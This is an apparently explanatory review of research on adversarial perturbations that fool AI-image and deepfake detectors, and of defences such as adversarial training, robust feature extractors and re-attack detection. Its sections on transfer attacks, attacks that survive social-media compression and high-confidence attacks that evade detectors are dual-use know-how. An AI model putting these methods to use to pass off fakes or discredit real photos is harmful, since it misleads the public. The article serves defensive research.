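A classifier that separates robins from cats can use shape and colour, which a small perturbation barely changes. An AI-image detector has to ignore most of that information, because a photograph and a generated picture can show the same robin. It relies instead on faint traces that the generator leaves. Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) describe one such trace in *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*. Many generators enlarge a smaller grid of numbers into a full picture, and this step leaves regular correlations between neighbouring pixels, which appear as spikes in the picture's frequency spectrum.

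A perturbation can be as strong as such a trace. Suppose a generator makes alternate pixels 2 brightness levels lighter and darker than a camera would. A detector that has learned this pattern could be very accurate. But an attacker allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 levels can subtract the pattern from a generated picture, or add it to a photograph, by changing each pixel by only 2. The perturbed fake no longer contains the pattern, so retraining cannot make this clue reliable. Ilyas and colleagues would call the pattern a useful but non-robust feature. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, likewise attribute the vulnerability of deepfake detectors to their dependence on subtle artefacts.

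Having only two classes also helps the attacker. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier may produce any of 999 wrong labels, but on a detector the only wrong label is the one the attacker wants. An attacker could also discredit a genuine photograph by making the detector label it as generated.

Hashmi and colleagues tested the twenty detectors on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 generated images. Under attack, the most accurate, OmniAID, fell from 93.25% to 0%, and eleven others also fell to 0%. D3, the detector that kept 1.75%, had started at 83.90%. Even without an attack, seven detectors labelled nearly everything a photograph and caught at most 5.5% of the generated images, so an attacker would rarely have needed a perturbation. Detectors based on reconstruction error, which measure how accurately an image generator can rebuild a picture, also fail. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based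 AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) reduced three of them to guessing or worse with perturbations of about 3/255 to 4/255.

### How RAID works

Eddoubi and colleagues built RAID, a benchmark of ready-made perturbed images, from 4,800 photographs and matching pictures that four image generators (Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and DeepFloyd IF) made from the photographs' captions. They gave the generated pictures the same file format and compression as the photographs, so that detectors could not use those differences to tell them apart. They then perturbed all 24,000 images to fool seven detectors at once. They used three attack methods at three perturbation budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255), which produced 216,000 perturbed images, but their experiments use only the PGD images.

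Four of the seven detectors are convolutional networks, one of which judges the image in patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The other three use CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to extract features for a small classifier. Eddoubi and colleagues retrained four of the seven because the published versions did badly on these images.

They measured performance with the AUROC, which does not depend on the detector's threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen generated image gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen photograph. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Because the attack perturbs both photographs and generated images, the AUROC can fall to 0, which means every photograph gets a higher "fake" score than every generated image.

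Before building the released set, the researchers tested each detector on perturbations computed for the other six. The table gives the AUROC. The clean scores appear to come from a different sample of images, so the drops are approximate.

| Detector design | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 without early downsampling | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
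| ResNet-50 on 9 × 9 patches | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| ConvNeXt, trained with reconstructed images | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CLIP, trained with reconstructed images | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, features from near the output | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, features from several layers | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Every detector did worse than random guessing at every perturbation budget, even though the attacker had no access to it. Perturbations computed directly on a detector were stronger, reducing its AUROC to 0.03 or less at a budget of 8/255. Random noise within the same budgets lowered the AUROC by only 10% to 16% on average, compared with 65% to 87% for the computed perturbations, so the detectors failed because of the attack rather than general damage to the image.

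The larger budgets distort the images considerably. The average LPIPS distance from the original, which is higher when images differ more, was 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, was 0.85, 0.63 and 0.47 at the same budgets. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend reporting results at 16/255 and 32/255, but viewers are most likely to notice something wrong at those budgets. A developer worried about inconspicuous attacks would learn more from the 8/255 images, especially those made with the strongest of the three attack methods. That method lowered the AUROC of left-out detectors by an average of 85.7% at 8/255, compared with 70.6% for PGD.

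### Transfer to unseen detectors

A perturbation computed on a single detector transfers mainly to detectors of similar design. At a perturbation size of 16/255, perturbations from one CLIP-based detector lowered the AUROC of the other CLIP-based detectors by at least 77.6%, but lowered the AUROC of the two ResNets that judge whole images by at most 5.5%. An attacker who attacks several designs at once does not need to know which one the target detector uses.

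Eddoubi and colleagues then tested the released images on nine detectors that had no part in making them. Other researchers had trained five of these independently:

| Detector | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| D3 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

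OmniAID and DDA failed badly, while the other three got worse but mostly stayed above 0.5 until the largest perturbation budget. The four detectors that Eddoubi and colleagues trained also held up fairly well, with scores falling from 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75 at 16/255.

A detector whose performance falls only moderately on RAID can still fail under direct attack. D3 kept an AUROC of 0.67 at 16/255, but lost nearly all its accuracy when Hashmi and colleagues attacked a version of it directly with half that perturbation budget. Eddoubi and colleagues also tested two commercial detectors on 50 generated images. Perturbing the images reduced Sightengine's accuracy from 66% to 0% and HIVE's from 60% to 44%. Both labelled all 50 unperturbed photographs correctly. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but Sightengine's drop is too large to be chance.

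### After social-media processing

RAID's images are stored without lossy compression, whereas social media platforms shrink and compress uploads. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether perturbations survive this processing. It used four detectors, 1,500 images and a budget of 8/255, and simulated two levels of processing. Medium processing, the closest to what platforms normally do, shrank each image to 75% of its size and saved it as a JPEG at quality 50. Heavy processing halved the size, used quality 20, and added blur and noise.

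The table gives the average AUROC. None of these perturbations was computed on the detector being tested.

| Perturbation | Unprocessed | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | 0.801 | 0.666 |
| PGD on one other detector | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.565 |
| PGD on the three other detectors | 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.500 |
| Strongest attack, on the three other detectors | 0.000 | 0.015 | 0.282 |
| One shared perturbation for many images | 0.076 | 0.410 | 0.528 |

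Processing weakened most attacks, but after medium processing the strongest one still made the detectors rank almost every photograph as more artificial than almost every fake. Heavy processing weakened that attack more, but also made the detectors much less useful on unperturbed images. Mavali and colleagues did not upload images to live platforms, whose terms of service often forbid such tests and whose compression can change.

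These near-zero scores probably overstate how well an attack would transfer to an unfamiliar detector. All four detectors were trained on the same image collection, so they may rely on similar features. Mavali and colleagues also attacked HIVE, which they could access only through its public website. On 200 images without any social-media processing, its AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.868 at 4/255 and 0.766 at 8/255.

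Even with that smaller fall, if HIVE set its threshold to wrongly flag 5% of photographs, it would catch 99% of the unperturbed fakes but only 30% of those perturbed at 8/255. HIVE confirmed the findings after the researchers reported them.

### Replacing the feature extractor

A developer can harden a CLIP-based detector without retraining all of it. Mavali and colleagues replaced CLIP with RobustCLIP, a version that other researchers had adversarially trained so that perturbations change its features little. They then trained only the detector's final layer, on ordinary images. The table gives the AUROC with the original CLIP and with two versions of RobustCLIP, trained at 2/255 and 4/255.

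| Test images | CLIP | RobustCLIP, 2/255 | RobustCLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.844 |
| Strongest attack, 8/255 | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.722 |
| Strongest attack, then medium processing | 0.060 | 0.757 | 0.772 |

This is a large gain for little training, though clean AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.07. But with the threshold set to flag 5% of photographs, the more robust version caught only 29.7% of the attacked fakes and 54.4% of the clean ones.

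The test was also not adaptive, because Mavali and colleagues reused the attacks from their main experiment, which they had computed mostly on ordinary detectors. The one attack that queried the hardened detectors was weak, leaving even the original CLIP detector with an AUROC of 0.662. RobustCLIP's weights are public, and an attacker who computed perturbations on RobustCLIP itself could probably reduce its performance much more.

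### Adversarial training on faces

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, adversarially trained whole detectors on three collections of face photographs and two of generated faces. A ResNet-50 trained normally on all five had at least 99.97% accuracy on clean images from each collection and 0% on images perturbed with PGD. After adversarial training, its accuracy under attack was between 70.8% and almost 100%, depending on the collection. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 99.7% for four collections but fell from 99.98% to 82.53% for the fifth, SDFace, whose faces came from Stable Diffusion. Adversarial training took 15 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for normal training.

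The detector did much worse on collections it had not been trained on. The next table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained only on LFW, a collection of photographs, and SFHQ, a collection of generated faces. Without adversarial training, its accuracy under attack was 0% on all three test collections.

| Unseen collection | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, adversarial training |
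|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 94.35% | 1.58% | 0.55% |
| Selfie (photographs) | 41.36% | 11.05% | 6.37% |
| SDFace (generated) | 86.89% | 99.39% | 64.50% |

Sun and colleagues present the rise in accuracy under attack on SDFace, from 0% to 64.5%, as a sign that robustness carries over to new data. The other two rows make this doubtful. Each collection contains only photographs or only fakes, so a detector that always answered "fake" would score 100% on SDFace and 0% on CelebA. The adversarially trained detector came close to this. When the researchers trained on CelebA and SDFace instead, the detector tended to answer "real", and its clean accuracy on the SFHQ fakes fell from 100% to 1.5%.

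Sun and colleagues also observed this failure on non-face images. On one such dataset, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 67.62% both with and without an attack because it gave the same answer for every image. They suggest that faces have more regular patterns, which make inconsistencies in generated images easier to learn.

A second version of their detector did better. It uses a diffusion model to reconstruct each image and gives the classifier only the difference between the image and its reconstruction. After adversarial training on all five collections, it scored above 99.7% on each, with or without an attack. When trained on LFW and SFHQ alone, it scored 72.1% on clean CelebA photographs and 28.0% on attacked ones. On SDFace, it scored 81.3% on clean images and 41.1% on attacked ones.

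These results probably overstate its robustness, because the attack was not adaptive. In Sun and colleagues' algorithm for computing perturbations, the gradient passes through the classifier but not the reconstruction step, so the perturbations are not optimized against the whole detector. On the Selfie photographs, accuracy was higher under attack (40.5%) than without it (25.6%), which an effective attack would not cause. They also don't state a perturbation budget in their description of the attack, so the figures are hard to compare with other studies.

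### When the attacker's model differs

Serrano and colleagues tested adversarial training in more realistic conditions, where the attacker does not have the defender's exact model. They trained five deepfake detectors of different designs on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of manipulated faces. They then tested the detectors on new images from that collection and on images from Celeb-DF, which was made with a different face-swapping method. The perturbation budget was 9/255. The benchmark, DUMB, is named for the ways attacker and defender can differ, which are dataset source, model architecture and the balance between classes, but the study kept the class balance the same.

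The table gives the clean AUROC and the percentage of attacked images that the detectors mislabelled, averaged over the detectors and three attack methods. "Same" and "other" indicate whether the attacker's model had the same design as the defender's.

| Training | FaceForensics++: clean AUROC | Same | Other | Celeb-DF: clean AUROC | Same | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.954 | 85.7% | 68.7% | 0.798 | 53.0% | 55.8% |
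| PGD images from the detector's own design | 0.955 | 20.2% | 34.2% | 0.817 | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Images from three attacks, own design | 0.951 | 1.1% | 20.1% | 0.821 | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Images from three attacks, all five designs | 0.943 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 0.829 | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On FaceForensics++, adversarial training greatly reduced errors under attack with almost no loss of performance on clean images, and training on perturbations from several model designs protected against attackers who used a different model. On Celeb-DF, the same methods slightly increased errors under attack. Some other mixtures of training images did slightly better than ordinary training, but the lowest error rates were still 47.5% against attackers using the same model design and 48.9% against those using another.

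The Celeb-DF figures don't isolate the effect of the perturbation, because they count every attacked image that a detector got wrong, including any it would have got wrong anyway, and the detectors were already much weaker on clean Celeb-DF images. The attackers' and defenders' models were all trained on FaceForensics++, so this part of the experiment changed the test images but not the attacker's training data. It therefore doesn't show how much a mismatch in training data would protect a detector. The drop in PGD's success against ordinary detectors of the same design, from 99.6% on FaceForensics++ to 65.1% on Celeb-DF, is also odd, because PGD with full access to a model normally works on almost any image.

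The large gains on FaceForensics++ also don't show that the detectors would resist an adaptive attack. Serrano and colleagues computed all the test perturbations on the detectors before hardening, so even the 1.1% comes from an attack computed on a model with the same architecture as the hardened detector but different weights. The detectors also seem to have learned to recognise particular attacks. Those trained on PGD images mislabelled at most 0.3% of images perturbed with PGD, but between 7% and 43% of those perturbed with FGSM, which is normally the weaker method.

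One likely reason is that Serrano and colleagues added a fixed set of perturbed images, which made up a fifth of the training data, instead of computing new ones at every training step.

### Robustness without adversarial training

Shahjahan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by giving detectors clues that attackers had not been trying to remove. They made three changes to D3:

- D3 already compares each image with a copy cut into shuffled patches, which hides what the picture shows. The new version also rotates the patches.
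- A noise-removal network estimates the image's noise, which the detector examines separately.
- The detector receives extra statistics, including kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values.

For $n$ numbers $c_i$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, kurtosis is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{c_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 .$$

If half of 100 frequency coefficients are 1 and half are −1, the kurtosis is 1. Replacing one of each with 10 and −10 triples the variance but raises the kurtosis to about 23. Kurtosis should therefore respond strongly to the isolated spikes that a generator leaves in the spectrum. Shahjahan and colleagues argue that attacks mostly change the mean and variance, not the kurtosis.

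On the main test set of attacked images, accuracy rose from 81.9% for the original D3 to 97.15% for the modified one. On four sets made with other attack models, the original scored between 75.2% and 85.9%, and the modified version scored between 91.2% and 94.8%. These attacks changed the content of generated pictures, for example by adding a smile, and added no pixel noise, so they were not adversarial perturbations in the usual sense. On RAID, average precision, which measures how well the detector ranks fakes above photographs, rose only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.873.

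The main improvement may also have little to do with robustness. The researchers trained the modified D3 partly on unattacked images from StyleCLIP, the image-editing system behind the main test set, but tested the original with its published weights. The original scored 80.8% on unattacked StyleCLIP images, slightly less than its 81.9% on the attacked ones. It apparently had trouble with StyleCLIP images in general, so training on some of them could account for much of the gain. The main results don't include the modified version's accuracy on unattacked images, which would help settle this.

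Kurtosis is unlikely to explain the gain in D3. As Shahjahan and colleagues describe it, D3 computes each feature's statistics from only three numbers, derived from the original image, the shuffled copy and the noise. The kurtosis of any three numbers that are not all equal is exactly 1.5, so it cannot distinguish one image from another.

This objection does not apply to the five older detectors they also modified, which compute kurtosis from many frequency coefficients. The best result was for a detector based on the discrete cosine transform. The strongest attack reduced the share of fakes it caught by 88 percentage points before the change and by 10 points after. For the detector that improved least, the loss under the same attack fell from 73 to 59 points.

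The researchers tried one preliminary adaptive attack on the modified cosine-transform detector. They adjusted fakes to match the kurtosis of real photographs, and the loss rose to about 30%. Attackers who know about this clue can therefore target it.

### Certifying photographs or giving no answer

Hashmi and colleagues propose that a detector should sometimes withhold a verdict. Their system tries to reproduce a picture with each of several known generators. If any generator succeeds, it could have made the picture, so the system gives no verdict. If they all fail, the system certifies the picture as authentic with respect to those generators.

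The system scores each picture from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse reproductions. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 1% of generated images would receive a certificate. They then perturbed generated images at 8/255 to raise their scores and set a second threshold that kept the error rate at 1% under this attack. For the generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the threshold rose only from 0.0365 to 0.038.

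This test was adaptive, since the attack targeted the system's own score. In another test, the attacker generated 100 images from one prompt, chose the one with the highest score and perturbed it. Its score rose only from 0.0148 to 0.0154, far below either threshold. But the attack used an approximate gradient of the reproduction process, which may have been a poor guide to the most harmful perturbation. Demchenko and colleagues easily made fakes harder to reconstruct when they attacked simpler systems directly. Hashmi and colleagues accept that a stronger attack could exceed their thresholds, in which case the defender would have to set new ones.

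A more immediate problem is that the system can certify fewer photographs as generators improve. In a sample of 3,000 images from Reddit, there were 1,116 that a 2022 generator could not reproduce. For generators released in 2024, there were between 55 and 79, so the system can give no verdict on more than 97% of the sample.

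## Detecting a perturbed image by perturbing it again

A defender can look for perturbed images by attacking every incoming image and measuring how easily its label changes. Most attacks aim for a small perturbation, so they tend to leave the image just past the decision boundary, and a second small perturbation sends it back. These detectors catch most perturbed images from attackers who don't know about them. An attacker who does know can push the image further past the boundary, and on a classifier without adversarial training the extra change can still be too small to notice.

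### Why perturbed images flip back

In the robin example, the attacker needed to change each value by 6.8/255 to reduce the margin to zero. If the attacker stops at 7/255, the classifier labels the image "cat" by a margin of about 0.1, and a further change of 0.2/255 restores "robin". Changing the label of the untouched photograph takes a change about 30 times as large.

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) measured this contrast with a score that estimates the smallest perturbation that would change an image's label. The score averaged 0.385 for 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. It averaged 0.0005 for images perturbed with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest successful perturbation, and 0.033 for those perturbed with the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. FGSM's single step can land well past the boundary, and its images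 averaged 0.274, not far below the clean average.

### Attack as Defense

Computing that score took about 19 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, so Zhao and colleagues count the steps an ordinary attack needs instead. The simpler version of their detector works as follows:

1. Attack 1,000 clean images with an iterative method such as BIM, stop each attack as soon as the label changes, and record the number of steps.
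2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of these counts, after transforming them if they are far from a normal distribution.
3. Attack each new image in the same way and record its count, $\alpha$.
4. Calculate $z = (\alpha-\mu)/\sigma$ and flag the image if $z$ is below −1.28, a threshold that wrongly flags about 10% of clean images.

Suppose clean images take 65 steps on average to change class, with a standard deviation of 20. An image that changes class after 14 steps has a $z$ of −2.55, so the detector flags it.

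A second version also uses examples of perturbed images. It finds the 100 known images with the most similar counts and classifies the new image as perturbed or unperturbed, depending on which most of them are. With four different attacks combined, this version was right on average for 99.4% of MNIST images, 92.3% of CIFAR-10 images and 94.5% of ImageNet images.

The table shows the AUROC for separating perturbed from clean images when the defender uses BIM. JSMA is an attack that changes as few pixels as possible. A dash marks a combination that Zhao and colleagues did not report.

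| Attack on the image | CIFAR-10, first network | CIFAR-10, second network | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.712 | 0.899 | 0.976 |
| BIM | 0.864 | – | – |
| JSMA | 0.955 | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| DeepFool | – | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.998 | 0.918 | 0.973 |

The first network labelled only 80.3% of clean test images correctly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the labels of many clean images were therefore also easy to flip, which would make clean images harder to separate from perturbed ones.

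On ImageNet, perturbed images changed label after an average of one query to the network, and clean ones after four. The BIM detector caught 95.2% of the perturbed images and passed 89.6% of the clean ones. The 10.4% false-alarm rate would be a problem for a moderation filter. If 10 of 10,000 uploads were perturbed, the detector would flag nine or ten of them along with about 1,040 clean images.

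### Counter-attack

Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, explain why this kind of test does so well against the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the version they analyse, the attacker starts from an image $x_0$ with label $y$ and minimizes

$$\|x-x_0\|_2^2 + a\,\max\Big(f_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y} f_k(x),\ 0\Big) .$$

The second term is the margin multiplied by a large constant $a$, and it vanishes once the image has crossed the boundary. The first term then pulls the image back towards the original, so a successful attack settles on the boundary.

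The defender runs the same attack again and measures the length of the new perturbation. Suppose the first attack stopped within a distance $r$ of the point it was converging to. Rottmann and colleagues prove that the second attack never moves more than $3r$ from that point, so its perturbation is at most $4r$ long. The longer the attacker refines the image, the smaller $r$ becomes, while clean images stay just as far from the boundary, so in the limit the length of the second perturbation perfectly separates attacked images from clean ones.

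The proof assumes, among other things, that the defender takes small enough steps and that the network is simple enough near the limit point. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with the attack's default settings, the AUROC still reached 0.997. Rottmann and colleagues do not claim that the method is impossible to bypass. The proof covers an attacker who wants the shortest possible perturbation, and an attacker who knows about the test no longer has that goal.

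### Recovering the original label

Rejecting a flagged image is not always enough, because a self-driving car that discards an image of a tampered stop sign still fails to stop. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (January 2026) describes a method that takes an image a detector has flagged, attacks it until the label changes, and uses the new label. The second attack lowers the score of the current, wrong class, and the nearest other class is usually the image's original class.

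In tests with seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a second perturbation recovered the original label for more than 90% of images. On CIFAR-10, BIM had moved images an average L2 distance of 0.27, but moving them another 0.0008 was enough to restore the original labels. Even the FGSM images needed only about 0.005, so the attacks in this test had stopped almost exactly at the decision boundary. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works against an attacker who uses up a fixed perturbation budget.

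Targeted attacks were harder to undo. When FGSM pushed CIFAR-10 images towards the class that the network ranked second, the method recovered 95.7% of the labels. It recovered 27.0% when the target was the third-ranked class and 12.2% when it was the fifth. FGSM had moved these images much further, and sometimes a different class lay between them and their original one. Iterative attacks aimed at the fifth-ranked class moved the images less, and the method recovered 77% to 88% of the labels.

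The method also turns the detector's false positives into classification errors. Combined with a version of Attack as Defense that passed 86.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it changed the label of every clean image the detector had wrongly flagged, so accuracy on clean images was also 86.6%.

### Blur, noise and masks

Other detectors change the image without using a gradient and check how the classifier's output changes. Feature squeezing simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or using fewer brightness levels, and flags it if the classifier's predictions before and after disagree. With 16 levels instead of 256, values of 100 and 104 both become 102, so squeezing removes a perturbation that changed one to the other. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that Sharma and Chen broke feature squeezing in 2018 with a stronger attack.

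A statistical test by Kevin Roth and colleagues repeatedly adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores shift as they do for perturbed images. It is not obvious that this should work, because if the boundary near a perturbed image were flat, noise would carry the image back across it at most half the time.

An experiment in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* suggests that the boundary is often not flat. The researchers made 25 noisy copies of each perturbed ImageNet image and took the most common label. With noise of L2 norm 1, this recovered the original label for 98.8% of images perturbed with BIM and 97.3% of those perturbed with DeepFool. The region of wrong answers around these images must be narrow, with the original class on most sides. The method did much worse against LocalSearch, a black-box attack that changes a few pixels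 drastically, recovering at most 42.1% of the labels at any noise level tried.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small dark square across the image and classify it at each of $n$ positions. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ with the square at position $i$, their score is the average entropy,

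$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij} .$$

Probabilities of 99% and 1% give an entropy of 0.08, and 60% and 40% give 0.97. Li and colleagues flag images whose entropy is above a threshold, which is 0.1 by default.

Li and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network with 96% accuracy and equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, so guessing would be right half the time. With a 7 × 7 square, the detector was right for 96.0% of images in the JSMA test, 90.0% for DeepFool, 76.0% for PGD and 62.5% for BIM. The BIM result is worse than it looks, because the reported figures imply that the detector flagged 56% of the clean images. All four scores are also somewhat optimistic, because they chose the best threshold separately for each attack, and a defender doesn't know which attack will be used.

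PGD and BIM usually keep raising the loss after the label has changed, which may explain why their images were more stable. The score also misses disagreement between positions, because it measures only how unsure the classifier is at each one. An image that the classifier confidently calls "cat" under half of the masks and "dog" under the other half would score close to zero. Li and colleagues did not test any adaptive attacks.

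### The same test on deepfake detectors

Kim, Kim and Woo tested whether deepfake detectors can reveal that someone has perturbed an image (*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, July 2026). They replaced each pixel value with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and measured how far the detector's "fake" logit moved. In a pilot with a simple CLIP-based detector, it moved by an average of 31 for perturbed images and 0.85 for real photographs. Converting the logits to probabilities would have hidden this difference, because the probabilities were already very close to 0 or 1.

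The best of six CLIP-based detectors was one called EFFORT. The table gives its AUROC for telling perturbed images from clean ones.

| Perturbed images | Uncompressed | After JPEG at quality 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own generated faces | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| AI-generated images, other attacks | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Face swaps | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Faces with altered expressions | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The other five detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.91 on uncompressed images. At JPEG quality 70 or below, EFFORT's signal was no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47 for face swaps. Compression seems to remove the same fine detail that the median filter does.

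Compression can also make a clean image look perturbed. Kim and colleagues first tried a method that compared how eight detectors responded to cropping, and it reached an AUROC of 0.981 in a pilot. On images from a public competition, the method wrongly flagged 6.7% of those with an estimated JPEG quality of at least 90 and 87.2% of those below 50. A detector for images from social media therefore has to be tested on compressed images. Kim and colleagues also accept that an attack designed against EFFORT could probably fool both the deepfake detector and the median test.

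### High-confidence attacks

The obvious way to escape a second attack is to move the image further past the boundary. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe how their attack does this. For a target class $t$, it minimizes the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a constant times

$$\max\Big(\max_{k\ne t} f_k(x') - f_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big) .$$

With $\kappa = 0$, the second term stops falling at the boundary, so the attacker gains nothing by going further. With $\kappa = 10$, it keeps falling until the target class leads by 10 logits.

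Zhao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. As $\kappa$ rose from 0 to 6, the average number of steps needed to flip an image back rose from 1.4 to about 24, while the perturbation's L2 norm only doubled, from 0.41 to 0.82.

The linear picture gives a rough estimate of how much larger a perturbation must be to evade the detector. Suppose a clean image is a distance $d$ from the boundary and the detector flags any image within a distance $r$ of it. The attacker then needs a perturbation of about $d + r$. But $r$ has to be smaller than $d$ for most clean images, or the detector would flag them too, so evasion should take less than twice the original perturbation. In the robin example, a detector that flags anything within 3/255 of the boundary raises the required perturbation from 6.8/255 to 9.8/255.

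On MNIST, evasion was harder than this estimate suggests. Against a classifier without adversarial training, the attack always succeeded when there was no detector. Attack as Defense caught every perturbed image up to $\kappa = 15$ and all but about 3% at $\kappa = 20$, where the perturbations were about twice as large as at $\kappa = 0$. This could be because the regions of wrong answers are narrow, like those in the noise experiment, so the attack may be unable to move an image far from a region's edges. A second detector, which flags large distortions, caught the remaining 3%.

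Zhao and colleagues did not report the equivalent test for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which matters because results on MNIST often fail to carry over. They considered an attacker who adds the defender's step count to the loss, but called this attack infeasible because the count has no gradient. Attackers often get around a missing gradient by using a smooth substitute, as they do for the rounding in JPEG. An attacker could also look for images on which the defender's search works badly, because the detector treats a failed search as a sign that the image is clean.

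### Ten detectors re-examined

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods from seven papers. None of the methods attacked the image a second time, although two used blurring or randomization. The others used a second neural network or statistics of the image and the classifier's internal values. Carlini and Wagner ran each method against three attackers: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it was trained but has no access to the trained detector.

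Six of the ten were much less effective than first believed, even against the first attacker, simply because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell perturbed images from clean ones. On MNIST, it caught 98% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about it. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial", whose score is highest exactly when the detector would flag the image. They then ran their usual attack, aiming for one of the ten ordinary classes. It succeeded every time, and the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the norm rose by less than 5%, but the detector was already poor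 there, flagging 40% of clean images when set to catch 70% of perturbed ones.

Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice of loss often made a detector look far more robust than it was. They advise researchers to test detectors on harder images than those in MNIST and to report false alarms as well as detections.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to distrust strong claims about detection. Suppose a detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for an image $x$. This means that it passes $x$ with the correct label, and that it either flags or correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Anyone who has such a detector can turn it into a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$:

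1. Run the detector on the incoming image $\hat x$. If it doesn't flag $\hat x$, return its label.
2. If it does, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it doesn't flag, and return the label of that image.

If the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$, the search must find an image that the detector passes, because $x$ is one and lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. Any image it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, and so at most $\varepsilon$ from $x$. The detector never passes an image that close to $x$ with a wrong label, so the label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

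The search in the second step is far too slow for the classifier to be practical on a real network, but Tramèr uses the construction to judge whether claims about detectors are plausible. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255, where the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. Researchers know of no way to gain that much robustness through slow computation, and the evidence suggests that training data limits robustness more than computation does. A claim to have built such a detector should therefore be as surprising as a claim to have built such a classifier.

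Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Carlini and Wagner (2017) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) had already broken many of them completely. The reduction doesn't prove that any particular detector fails, and it doesn't rule out high detection rates against attackers who don't know about the detector.

The construction also works in reverse, giving a perfect version of the re-attack test. The test uses a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ and flags any image whose label can change within $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ and the resulting image is misclassified but not flagged. Then every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it has the same wrong label, including the midpoint between it and $x$. But the midpoint is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, so the robust classifier must label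 it correctly, which is a contradiction.

The detector also flags every clean image whose label an attacker could change, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. With an ordinary network, it would flag nearly everything at the usual perturbation sizes. With the best CIFAR-10 network, which has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, it would protect about three-quarters of images against changes of up to 16/255.

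### Does evasion have to be visible?

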